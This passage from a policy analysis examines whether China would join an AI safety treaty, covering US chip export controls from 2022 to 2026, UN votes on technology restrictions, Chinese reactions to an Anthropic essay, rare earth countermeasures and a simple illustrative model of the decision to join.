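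Equal limits seem to have helped the chemical treaty, but its members also had less to lose. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons before the talks finished, and neither depended on them. India and Pakistan had promised each other in August 1992 to give theirs up. No major power thinks it can do without advanced AI, so equal limits on it would require every leading country to give up something it values much more than chemical weapons.

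### How many countries share the complaint

China has taken its criticism of the supplier clubs to the UN General Assembly. In 2021, it introduced a resolution urging countries to lift unnecessary restrictions on developing countries' peaceful use of technology, without affecting their obligations to prevent the spread of weapons. China's foreign ministry listed 27 sponsors in *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba, Ethiopia and Algeria, but not India, Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa.

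The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The UN General Assembly (2022) passed another resolution with the same title a year later. In November 2024, a committee of the UN General Assembly (2024) voted 87 to 53, with 22 abstentions, to keep one paragraph of a new draft. A committee vote on one paragraph is not strictly comparable with a vote on a whole resolution, but support had at least not collapsed.

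These totals are only a rough measure of how widely governments resent the restrictions, because some countries may have voted for the resolution to please China, and some that share the complaint may have abstained to avoid offending the United States. In 2021, about 40 percent of UN members voted for it. China presents its position as support for the Non-Aligned Movement's demands, but the movement has about 120 members, so at least 40 of them did not vote in favour.

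Almost all the countries that voted for the resolution also belong to the treaties. Only five UN members are outside the NPT, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Therefore, at least 73 of the 78 countries that voted for the resolution in 2021 were complaining about restrictions on nuclear, chemical and other technology while remaining in the NPT.

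## What has the United States already restricted, and what is left to threaten or offer?

China stood to lose trade it still had if it stayed out of the ozone treaty. The United States has restricted China's purchases of AI chips since October 2022, so a treaty that denied chips to non-parties might add little to the restrictions China already faces. The treaty's main inducement would be relief from existing controls, and the United States would have to provide most of that relief.

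### The controls of 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The lower speed kept the chips legal to sell to China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

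In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap that had let chips with slower connections through. It did so by looking at a chip's total processing performance, which is its arithmetic speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that still ran finished models well.

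The United States also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with its own. In 2024, it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. It also claimed authority over more of the chips and equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second administration tightened the controls, then eased some of them in return for money or Chinese concessions. In the first half of 2025, it required Nvidia to get a license to sell its H20 chip to China. In August, it approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. It also imposed a license requirement on chip design software, then dropped it in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms.

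Some of the relief was temporary from the start. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused for one year a rule that extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, if the government received 25 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the chips go from factories in Taiwan to the United States, where they undergo a security review and are charged a 25 percent import tariff, and then to China. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people say that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve H200 sales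 faster.

In March 2026, the administration also considered a worldwide licensing system for AI chip exports. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the leaked draft. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the lightest checks, and larger buyers would have needed advance approval. For projects above 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to invest in American AI. News outlets reported the plan on 5 March, and the administration had withdrawn it by 13 March.

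In the next major change, the administration tightened restrictions on 16 November by releasing a rule on renting chips by remote access. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, notes that Trump left that day for a trip to Asia on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a friendly meeting that left the dispute over chips unresolved. A wider trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027.

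According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The decision therefore came from the centre of government, while the president was preparing to negotiate with China.

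### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, governs direct sales. Officials judge applications to sell China the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, provided that:

- the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out;
- shipments of that product to China and Macau stay at or below half of those to American customers;
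- the sales do not delay American orders;
- an independent American laboratory tests the chips before export.

Exports of faster chips face a presumption of denial, as do exports of any of these chips to Chinese companies' operations outside China. The Congressional Research Service says some lawyers regard such a presumption as an effective ban. So a Chinese company may be able to bring H200s to Shanghai but not to its own data centre in Malaysia.

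The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers rented computing power. Suppliers now need a license to sell advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 chip has just under 16,000 units, so a Chinese company could rent about 760 of them before the rule applied.

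Officials will judge these applications case by case too. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license or face future restrictions on their own supplies. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also adds license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the administration sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to China.

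The following table compares what members of a new treaty could still take away from China with what they could give back.

| Item | China's access now | Left to threaten | Left to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips faster than the H200 | Presumption of denial | Almost nothing | Normal sales |
| H200 and similar chips | Licensed case by case, with a volume cap and a 25 percent charge | Loss of licensed sales | No cap or charge |
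| Large blocks of rented chips | License needed | Loss of licensed rentals | Unrestricted rental |
| High-bandwidth memory | Restricted since 2024 | Little | Normal sales |
| Chipmaking equipment | Most advanced machines restricted, many others on sale | Loss of remaining sales and servicing | The most advanced machines |

Tighter restrictions on chipmaking equipment are probably the largest threat the United States has left, but Congress may impose them before any treaty exists. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes the MATCH Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced on 2 April 2026. The bill would tighten American controls and press the Netherlands and Japan to match them. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), it would stop the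 Dutch company ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, putting up to $9 billion in sales at risk.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and his foreign minister insisted that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. Both object mainly to Washington deciding for its allies. The Netherlands might accept similar limits in a treaty it had helped to negotiate, although ASML would still lose the sales.

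The United States has also begun to restrict access to AI models themselves. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. A treaty that withheld models from non-parties would therefore also start from trade that is already restricted.

### What denial still costs China

Chinese companies still spend heavily on foreign technology, which suggests that domestic substitutes are scarce or inferior. In 2025, a US House committee found that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of advanced foreign equipment in a year, according to GuruFocus' *U.S. Eyes New Chip Export Limits After $38 Billion China Sales Surge*. Sales to China by five leading suppliers had risen 66 percent since 2022 and made up nearly 39 percent of their revenue.

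Some of this may have been stockpiling by companies that expected tighter controls, but demand has lasted. Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, and that its chief executive expects new Chinese chip plants to support demand in 2027 and beyond. This is evidence that China is rapidly building its own chip industry and using foreign machines to do so.

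Memory is another weak point for China. The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2025 that some experts saw high-bandwidth memory as a key chokepoint in producing Huawei's Ascend series, China's best-known AI chips. It also reported that China was pressing Washington to relax its controls on this memory, which suggests that China can't easily make it at home. But China does not value every kind of access equally. It discouraged its companies from buying some of the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for them.

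Smuggling weakens the effect of US chip restrictions on China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. For comparison, in November 2025 the United States approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Smuggling is hard to measure and the estimate comes from one firm, but there is now little doubt that it happens. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China.

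Smuggled chips are also evidence of demand, since buyers accept legal risk to get them, and so are rented chips. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule. Chinese customers would have had little reason to place such large orders abroad if they could easily have found equivalent chips at home, though some may have wanted Nvidia's software as much as its hardware.

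These figures suggest that China would gain a lot from normal trade. They also suggest that a treaty could still threaten China with some losses, because countries such as Malaysia and Singapore could do more to stop smuggling as treaty members than Washington can alone. None of the figures directly measures how many AI chips China makes or how good they are.

The gap between American and Chinese models is a less useful guide to how much the chip controls have hurt China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the gap was around six months, which means that the controls have not kept Chinese companies from following closely. But the gap might have been shorter, or have closed, if China had been able to buy the best chips. And a company that can train a good model may still lack the chips to run it for hundreds of millions of users.

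### Is computing power still a strong lever?

Supporters of the controls think chips and equipment are among Washington's best sources of power over China. McGuire's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Protecting the Foundation*, calls the controls one of the most powerful tools American policymakers have in technological competition with China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, argues that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, cited by Fudan University, warned that selling every chip newly eligible under the January rule could narrow the technological gap.

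If they are right, an offer to restore supply would be very valuable to China, but it would also be very hard to make, because the people who value the chips most are also the most opposed to China having them.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British think tank Chatham House, gives three reasons to doubt that chips are a lasting chokepoint. Smugglers get around the controls. Developers can improve models through better algorithms without using more computing power. Countries also increasingly compete over how widely they use AI, and small models running on ordinary hardware can be valuable for that. The comment also says that American policy has been too inconsistent for allies to plan around.

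Smuggling does weaken US leverage. The argument about algorithms is less convincing, because a company whose algorithms get more from each chip may want more chips. The comment's main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at much lower cost than its American rivals. But DeepSeek used Nvidia H800s, which were legal until October 2023, so its success is partly evidence that the early controls were loose. Even according to the comment, the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

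The point about widespread use could support either side. Small models need few chips each, but a country that uses AI throughout its economy needs a lot of computing power in total.

Chatham House mostly argues that controls will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Even if that is true, China could still value relief from them, just as a high tariff that fails to keep out imports can still be worth removing. Chatham House's criticism of Washington's inconsistency matters more for a treaty, because an offer of relief is useful in negotiations only if China expects to receive what it was promised.

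Chip export controls are also likely to give the United States less leverage over time. Nvidia's Huang argues that restrictions help Huawei by giving it a protected market, and ASML's chief financial officer says the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese competitors. Both companies want to keep selling to China, but a think tank report, CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, also finds that the controls have clearly accelerated China's push for self-reliance, while making limited progress towards their goals. That push predates the controls, since China adopted a plan in 2014 to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030.

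### Would Washington deliver relief?

Washington showed in 2025 and 2026 that it will lift controls. It did so in exchange for magnets in July 2025 and for a share of revenue the following month. But neither exchange involved limits on China's AI development or inspections of it, which a treaty would require. The January rule also works against such a bargain, because its conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". China could comply fully with a safety treaty and still break that condition by catching up.

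An administration that wanted to offer more would face opposition in Congress. When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). One House bill, H.R. 6875, would block licenses for certain chips to China unless Congress passed a law approving them, so a president who had promised those chips would need a new vote to deliver them.

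Relief that depends on a license rule is also easy to reverse. The bureau published the January rule and put it into effect on the same day, without first asking for public comment, and could withdraw it just as quickly. The 25 percent charge also has a legal problem, because American law forbids fees connected with export licenses and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service notes that if a court struck down the charge, the government could then refuse the licenses.

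### A small threat and an uncertain offer

The United States can no longer threaten to cut off chips that China has already lost, but it can offer to restore access to them. In the earlier model of the decision to join, existing controls therefore move value from *D*, the added loss from staying out, to *A*, the access gained by joining. If China were sure of regaining access, this shift would not change the threshold for joining, because only the sum of *A* and *D* affects it.

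China has good reason to be unsure. Let *q* be the probability that Washington would lift its controls after China complied, assuming that the members' motive really was safety. This is separate from *p*, the probability that the motive is containment, since a sincere president could still lose a vote in Congress. A government now joins if

(1 − *p*)(*qA* + *D*) + *M* > *C* + *pS*.

The table gives the highest *p* at which a government would still join. It keeps the earlier illustrative values for side payments, compliance costs and the political cost of yielding, and the total value of access is 6 in both rows.

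| Government's position | *q* = 1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still has most of its access (*A* = 1, *D* = 5) | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Has already lost most of it (*A* = 5, *D* = 1) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

A country that can still import chips has little need to trust Washington to lift restrictions, because joining mostly protects trade it already has. For a country already under restrictions, as China is, doubt that they would be lifted can remove the reason to join. If *q* fell to 0.2, even a government certain of the members' good intentions would only break even by joining.

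Adopting new controls before a treaty exists makes this worse. Suppose the MATCH Act moved another 0.5 from *D* to *A*. With *q* at 0.5, China's threshold would fall from 0.20 to 0.17, because Washington would have replaced a threat with a promise that China only half believes. If Chinese manufacturers instead reduced the value of renewed access from 5 to 3, the threshold would fall to 0.08.

Most other countries are closer to the first row. They can still buy advanced American chips, although Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licenses for most purchases. A treaty would threaten them with the loss of existing trade, as the ozone treaty threatened South Korea.

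## How does China read American chip controls?

China's willingness to accept inspections in return for chips depends partly on what it thinks the restrictions are for. Chinese officials and state media often describe American technology policy as an attempt to dominate AI or hold China back, and the government has been trying for years to reduce its reliance on American technology. But in September 2026, with the chip controls still in force, it agreed to a dialogue with Washington on AI risks. Suspicion has therefore not kept China from talks, though there is much less evidence on whether it would keep China from signing a treaty.

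### How economic networks become weapons

Weaponised interdependence is a state's use of its control over central points in economic networks to watch or coerce others. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how states can acquire this power without planning to. A bank gains more by joining a payment system with thousands of members than by joining a small one, so the large system keeps growing. Firms at the centre of a network also learn from their many partners, which attracts more partners. Eventually most banks and firms depend on a few hubs, and any that left a hub on its own would lose its connections.

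Businesses build hubs to save money or gain market power, and governments find political uses for them later. Many hubs are in the United States and other rich countries, because Western firms dominated innovation when these networks formed.

A government with authority over a hub can learn what adversaries are doing from the traffic that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut adversaries off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

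The government also needs laws that let it give orders to the hub. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could use SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers, both to collect information and to cut countries off. On the internet, American agencies could collect vast amounts of data, but they had no legal means of making American companies cut other countries off. In some markets, such as oil, no state has this kind of power because there are too many sellers for one state to control the supply.

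Farrell and Newman tested their theory on finance and the internet, but it also fits advanced chips well because few companies supply them. Farrell later described how the first Trump administration used an obscure regulation, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, to claim authority over chips made outside the United States. It first used the rule against Huawei. The Biden administration then applied it to Russia and to China's purchases of advanced AI chips.

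The US government has also used the chip industry to gather information. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked chipmakers such as TSMC to share data on inventories and demand, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she could compel them if they refused. Farrell says the data would have revealed intimate details of the business of TSMC's customers.

An AI treaty would rely on members refusing to sell chips to non-parties and on inspectors recording who held which chips and where. A government that trusted the members could accept that record as a safety measure, but one that feared containment might see it as a way for the countries best placed to cut off its chip supply to learn how much computing power it had and where.

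Farrell and Newman also expected this kind of power to provoke resistance. States that are targets, or fear becoming targets, may withdraw from the network, use their own position in it against the stronger state, or rebuild it so that they are less exposed. The more often a powerful state uses its hubs as weapons, the more reason others have to respond in these ways. Farrell and Newman did not claim to predict which response a particular country would choose, so this part of the theory is hard to refute because almost any countermeasure would fit it.

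### How dependence became a threat

Their 2019 article already included a Chinese example, the 2018 US move to cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its foreign suppliers. The decision appeared to have prompted the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. *A Policymaker’s Guide to China’s Technology Security Strategy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, similarly describes how the ZTE controls alarmed Chinese policymakers.

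Tan et al. (2025), a team that included Farrell and Newman, looked for this change in the language of the Chinese state. For *Driven to Self-Reliance*, they used software to track how phrases spread through the government between 2005 and 2022. Some phrases were about technological security, such as "network security" and "data sovereignty", and others were about decoupling, such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance". Farrell explains the method in Programmable Mutter's *Why China is going it alone on technology*. He concludes that the government began to pay real attention to technological risk at two moments, when it discovered what the United States could do and when it discovered what the United States was doing.

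China had depended on foreign chips long before its officials treated that dependence as an urgent danger. *Driven to self-reliance* therefore revises the original theory, arguing that "knowledge shocks", more than the structure of the network, determine how a government weighs the gains from technological cooperation against the risks. If that is right, a single cutoff could undo the trust that a treaty had built over years of reliable supply.

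The phrase counts are useful because Chinese officials use this language with one another, not only with foreigners. Fabian's warning about the ozone treaty was likewise addressed to his own ministry. But officials also repeat whatever their leader says, and by 2020 Xi Jinping was presenting technological self-reliance as a matter of national survival. Chinese leaders have talked about self-reliance since the 1930s, so the controls did not create the idea.

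China's fear of depending on foreign chips also doesn't prove that it sees the controls as containment. A government could think Washington's motives were innocent and still not want one foreign country to control its supply of chips. It would also have reason to build substitutes if it expected an earthquake in Taiwan to disrupt that supply.

Official accusations come closer to showing what China believes about American motives. In July 2026, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemony" after reports that American officials might sanction Chinese AI companies for "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), the ministry said the United States was using unfounded accusations to stigmatise Chinese companies, and that China would take all necessary measures in response.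 In the same statement, the ministry asked Washington for more dialogue on AI.

Such statements are partly bargaining, but the January 2026 licensing rule gives the suspicion a factual basis, because its conditions are meant to keep China's computing behind America's.

### What the Chinese public thinks

*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China, which offer some evidence about how the Chinese public would react to a concession. American protectionism reduced respondents' support for trade, partly because they wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular. Parallel experiments found the same for cooperation on technology. The researchers also ran an experiment in Argentina to check the finding outside China. Argentina is not a strategic rival of the United States, so people can apparently react this way without suspecting containment.

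In another randomised experiment, described in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded Chinese internet users of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share their data. This looks like a small rally effect, if respondents saw sharing data as a way to help Chinese companies.

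China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026) also reports survey evidence of public support for retaliating against new American tariffs or export sanctions, even if that harmed China's economy. Respondents preferred restricting exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics, to investing in China's chip industry.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* found that only 17 percent of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a friend in spring 2025. Even so, the public wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment in its policy towards Washington.

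None of these studies measured what people thought the chip controls were for, or whether they thought China should join an AI treaty. People in China may also be careful about what they tell a pollster, and their government can ignore them more easily than an elected one could. The studies are most relevant to *S*, which in the earlier model is the political damage from yielding to a rival. They suggest that this damage is real, though a public that wants some cooperation would probably let its leaders join an agreement that looked equal.

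### The reaction to Amodei's essay

The closest thing to a real test came on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development and continued chip restrictions on China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on China's use of data centres abroad. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both endorsed the essay.

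Chinese state media responded to the Anthropic CEO's essay within a day. On 13 September, Beijing Daily published *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), whose title says that America's "tech right" has produced a Cold War script aimed at Chinese AI. An editorial in the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, said the essay looked like a plea for safety but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the editorial as saying the real agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development".

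The foreign ministry was milder. When a reporter asked about the essay, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. He had a reason to be restrained, because he would be helping to present a summit between Xi and Trump planned for ten days later.

The editorial's interpretation was not unreasonable, because Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had openly stated a wish to keep China behind. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times report, quotes his prediction that his measures would slow China enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. Anthropic had argued in an earlier paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI, and had credited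 export controls with defending their advantage.

Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that this contradicted the call for restrictions. One argument for doing both is that a country with a longer lead can slow down without its rival overtaking it. But China would have to accept being further behind for everyone's safety, and trust the leader to use the time well. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research organisation, asked in comments to the Associated Press what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power.

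Some of the Chinese criticism was about money rather than containment. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese competitors. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with him, said AI companies gain political importance and higher valuations by making their technology sound dangerous. Indian critics of the ozone treaty had made a similar complaint about DuPont. But Chinese critics of the essay also made accusations about national rivalry, so answering the commercial accusation alone would not have satisfied them.

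The suspicion has spread to some of the Chinese engineers who know American AI researchers best. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match or surpass his specialist skill within a year and felt trapped in an arms race. He wanted to spread advanced AI cheaply and openly because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do so. He likened Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Online comments were mostly supportive, and several prominent Chinese outlets covered the post sympathetically.

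One viral post is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers think in general, but it shows that people can fear AI without supporting a slowdown proposed by American companies. Zhang adds that political analysts in Beijing tend to look for commercial or electoral motives and evidence of a coordinated plot. At a conference in Seoul, a Chinese acquaintance was baffled to hear that Amodei might simply believe that democracies should stay ahead. Statements of sincere concern may therefore do little to lower *p*, the probability China assigns to containment being the motive.

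The episode is a poor test of how China would respond to a neutral treaty. Chinese media would have denounced the essay whether Beijing objects to every proposal to deny it chips or only to those that aim to keep China behind. To find out which is true, someone would have to offer China chips on the same terms as every other country that complied. Amodei was an executive making a public argument and had no such offer to make on a government's behalf.

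The reaction shows how easily an openly competitive chip policy can discredit a safety proposal attached to it. The Global Times dismissed the safety argument as a cover, even though parts of the Chinese government were themselves worried about AI risks. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage those risks. Nobody can know whether Chinese newspapers would have welcomed a slowdown proposed without chip restrictions, but they would have had less to quote against it.

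### Rare earths and China's own export controls

Besides complaining about the controls, China is building substitutes for foreign chips and has used the supply chains it controls as leverage. For years it restricted rare earths informally, as when Japan lost access to them in 2010, and outsiders could argue about whether a policy existed. In 2025 it announced formal rules. According to Farrell, China claimed authority over the whole chip supply chain on the grounds that chips use rare earths processed in China.

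China's rules closely copied the American ones. In theory, companies outside China would have needed a licence from Beijing to trade in products ranging from cars to computer chips, and Beijing would have refused licences to American and European weapons manufacturers. China also effectively banned exports of rare earth processing equipment, which would help it keep its chokepoint in rare earths for longer. Companies applying for licences had to supply extensive information about their business, which would also help Beijing monitor them.

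The chip controls were only one reason China restricted mineral exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence* explains that China used its control of critical minerals in response to American tariffs, and that its export rules threatened to shut down the American car industry. This pressure won China relief from American controls on chip design software in July 2025. More than a year later, Washington was still negotiating to get mineral shipments back to what the White House called "appropriate levels".

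On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, sets out what they would cover:

| Activity | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Deploying a model abroad that contains restricted technology | Controlled |
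| Selling access to a model through a website, app or programming interface | Not controlled |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers | Not controlled |
| Exporting open-source technology, or running a Chinese company's own computing centre abroad | Simplified licensing |

The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI systems that write and modify malware on their own. It took public comments until 15 November. The exemptions would let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep winning customers abroad while the government gained more control over the underlying technology.

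This proposal weakens the idea that China objects in principle to restricting AI exports for safety, since China apparently accepts that reason when it writes the rules. China's motives are also as hard to separate as Washington's, because its controls could both prevent misuse and protect its position against the United States. A country that lost access to Chinese technology might suspect the second motive.

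Countermeasures could make China either more or less willing to join a treaty. Better domestic chips reduce the value of access to foreign ones. Control of rare earths, on the other hand, gives China a way to punish Washington for breaking a promise, which could raise *q*, the probability that Washington would lift its controls after China complied. The earlier illustrative model shows how these effects might combine for a country that has already lost most of its access:

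| Change | Highest *p* at which China would join |
|---|---|
| None (*A* = 5, *q* = 0.5) | 0.20 |
| Domestic chips reduce the value of access (*A* = 3) | 0.08 |
| Rare earths make American promises more reliable (*q* = 0.75) | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.17 |

With these invented numbers, the two effects nearly cancel. Mutual vulnerability can replace some of the trust that the two governments lack. Lee told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other cannot establish a technological chokepoint over it. If neither country succeeds, each will have something to lose by cheating. But the same leverage could make a dispute much more destructive, and China might use it to demand relief from the controls without accepting any limits on AI.

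### Talks while the controls were in force

Twelve days after Amodei's essay, Xi met Trump at the White House. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session scheduled for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on regular contact between officials could make relations more stable.

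In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that the arrangement left unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

Chinese scholars were already treating AI risks as a separate matter from chips. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), published on the day of the summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University distinguished competition over chips, models and export controls from shared dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents. He said China and the US were looking for ways to stop friction in one area from disrupting their whole relationship. His colleague Zhou Bo thought the two countries should develop common rules if possible. Because China Daily is a state newspaper, the article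 probably reflects what the government wanted foreigners to hear, which in this case makes it more informative about policy.

November was a better test of this separation because the new American limits on renting chips came out only three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. They also discussed superintelligence without defining it. The phrase "minimum guardrails" is vague, and a financial news site is weak evidence of a firm commitment.

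Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said more specifically that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side had explained how this would work. Ng quotes George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, as saying that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that easy agreements could build trust.

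China went ahead with the meeting even though the November restrictions gave it an obvious occasion to cancel, which shows that new restrictions do not automatically end talks on AI safety. It may have had other reasons to go ahead, since it was hosting a regional summit and both sides wanted to preserve their trade truce.

It does not show that China had stopped believing the United States was trying to contain it. An incident channel can be most valuable between governments that distrust each other, because they are the most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 while each was openly trying to limit the other's power. A government gives up little by joining such a channel, which requires no inspections and does not depend on a promise of future chips. In the model, *C* is close to zero, and a high *p* may even be a reason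 to take part.

### Who is blocking binding rules?

Under a treaty, China would have to accept much more, including inspections and limits on training, before it could be sure that chip supplies would resume. If China reads the controls as containment, that is therefore much more likely to prevent a binding agreement than to prevent talks, although the evidence for this is mostly theoretical.

The events of 2026 cannot confirm that Chinese suspicion prevents a treaty, because the American president did not want binding rules either and the United States had offered no treaty for China to refuse. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two leaders took the same positions again in Shenzhen.

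Xi's position is also easy to hold while Trump rejects it. China can call for international safeguards, and win credit abroad for doing so, without deciding how many inspectors to admit or which computing clusters to declare. If a future American administration proposed a treaty with specific limits and a schedule for restoring chip sales, Beijing would have to make those decisions, and rejecting the treaty out of suspicion of American motives would mean forgoing those sales.

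## Does talk of AI dominance make a neutral treaty harder to believe?

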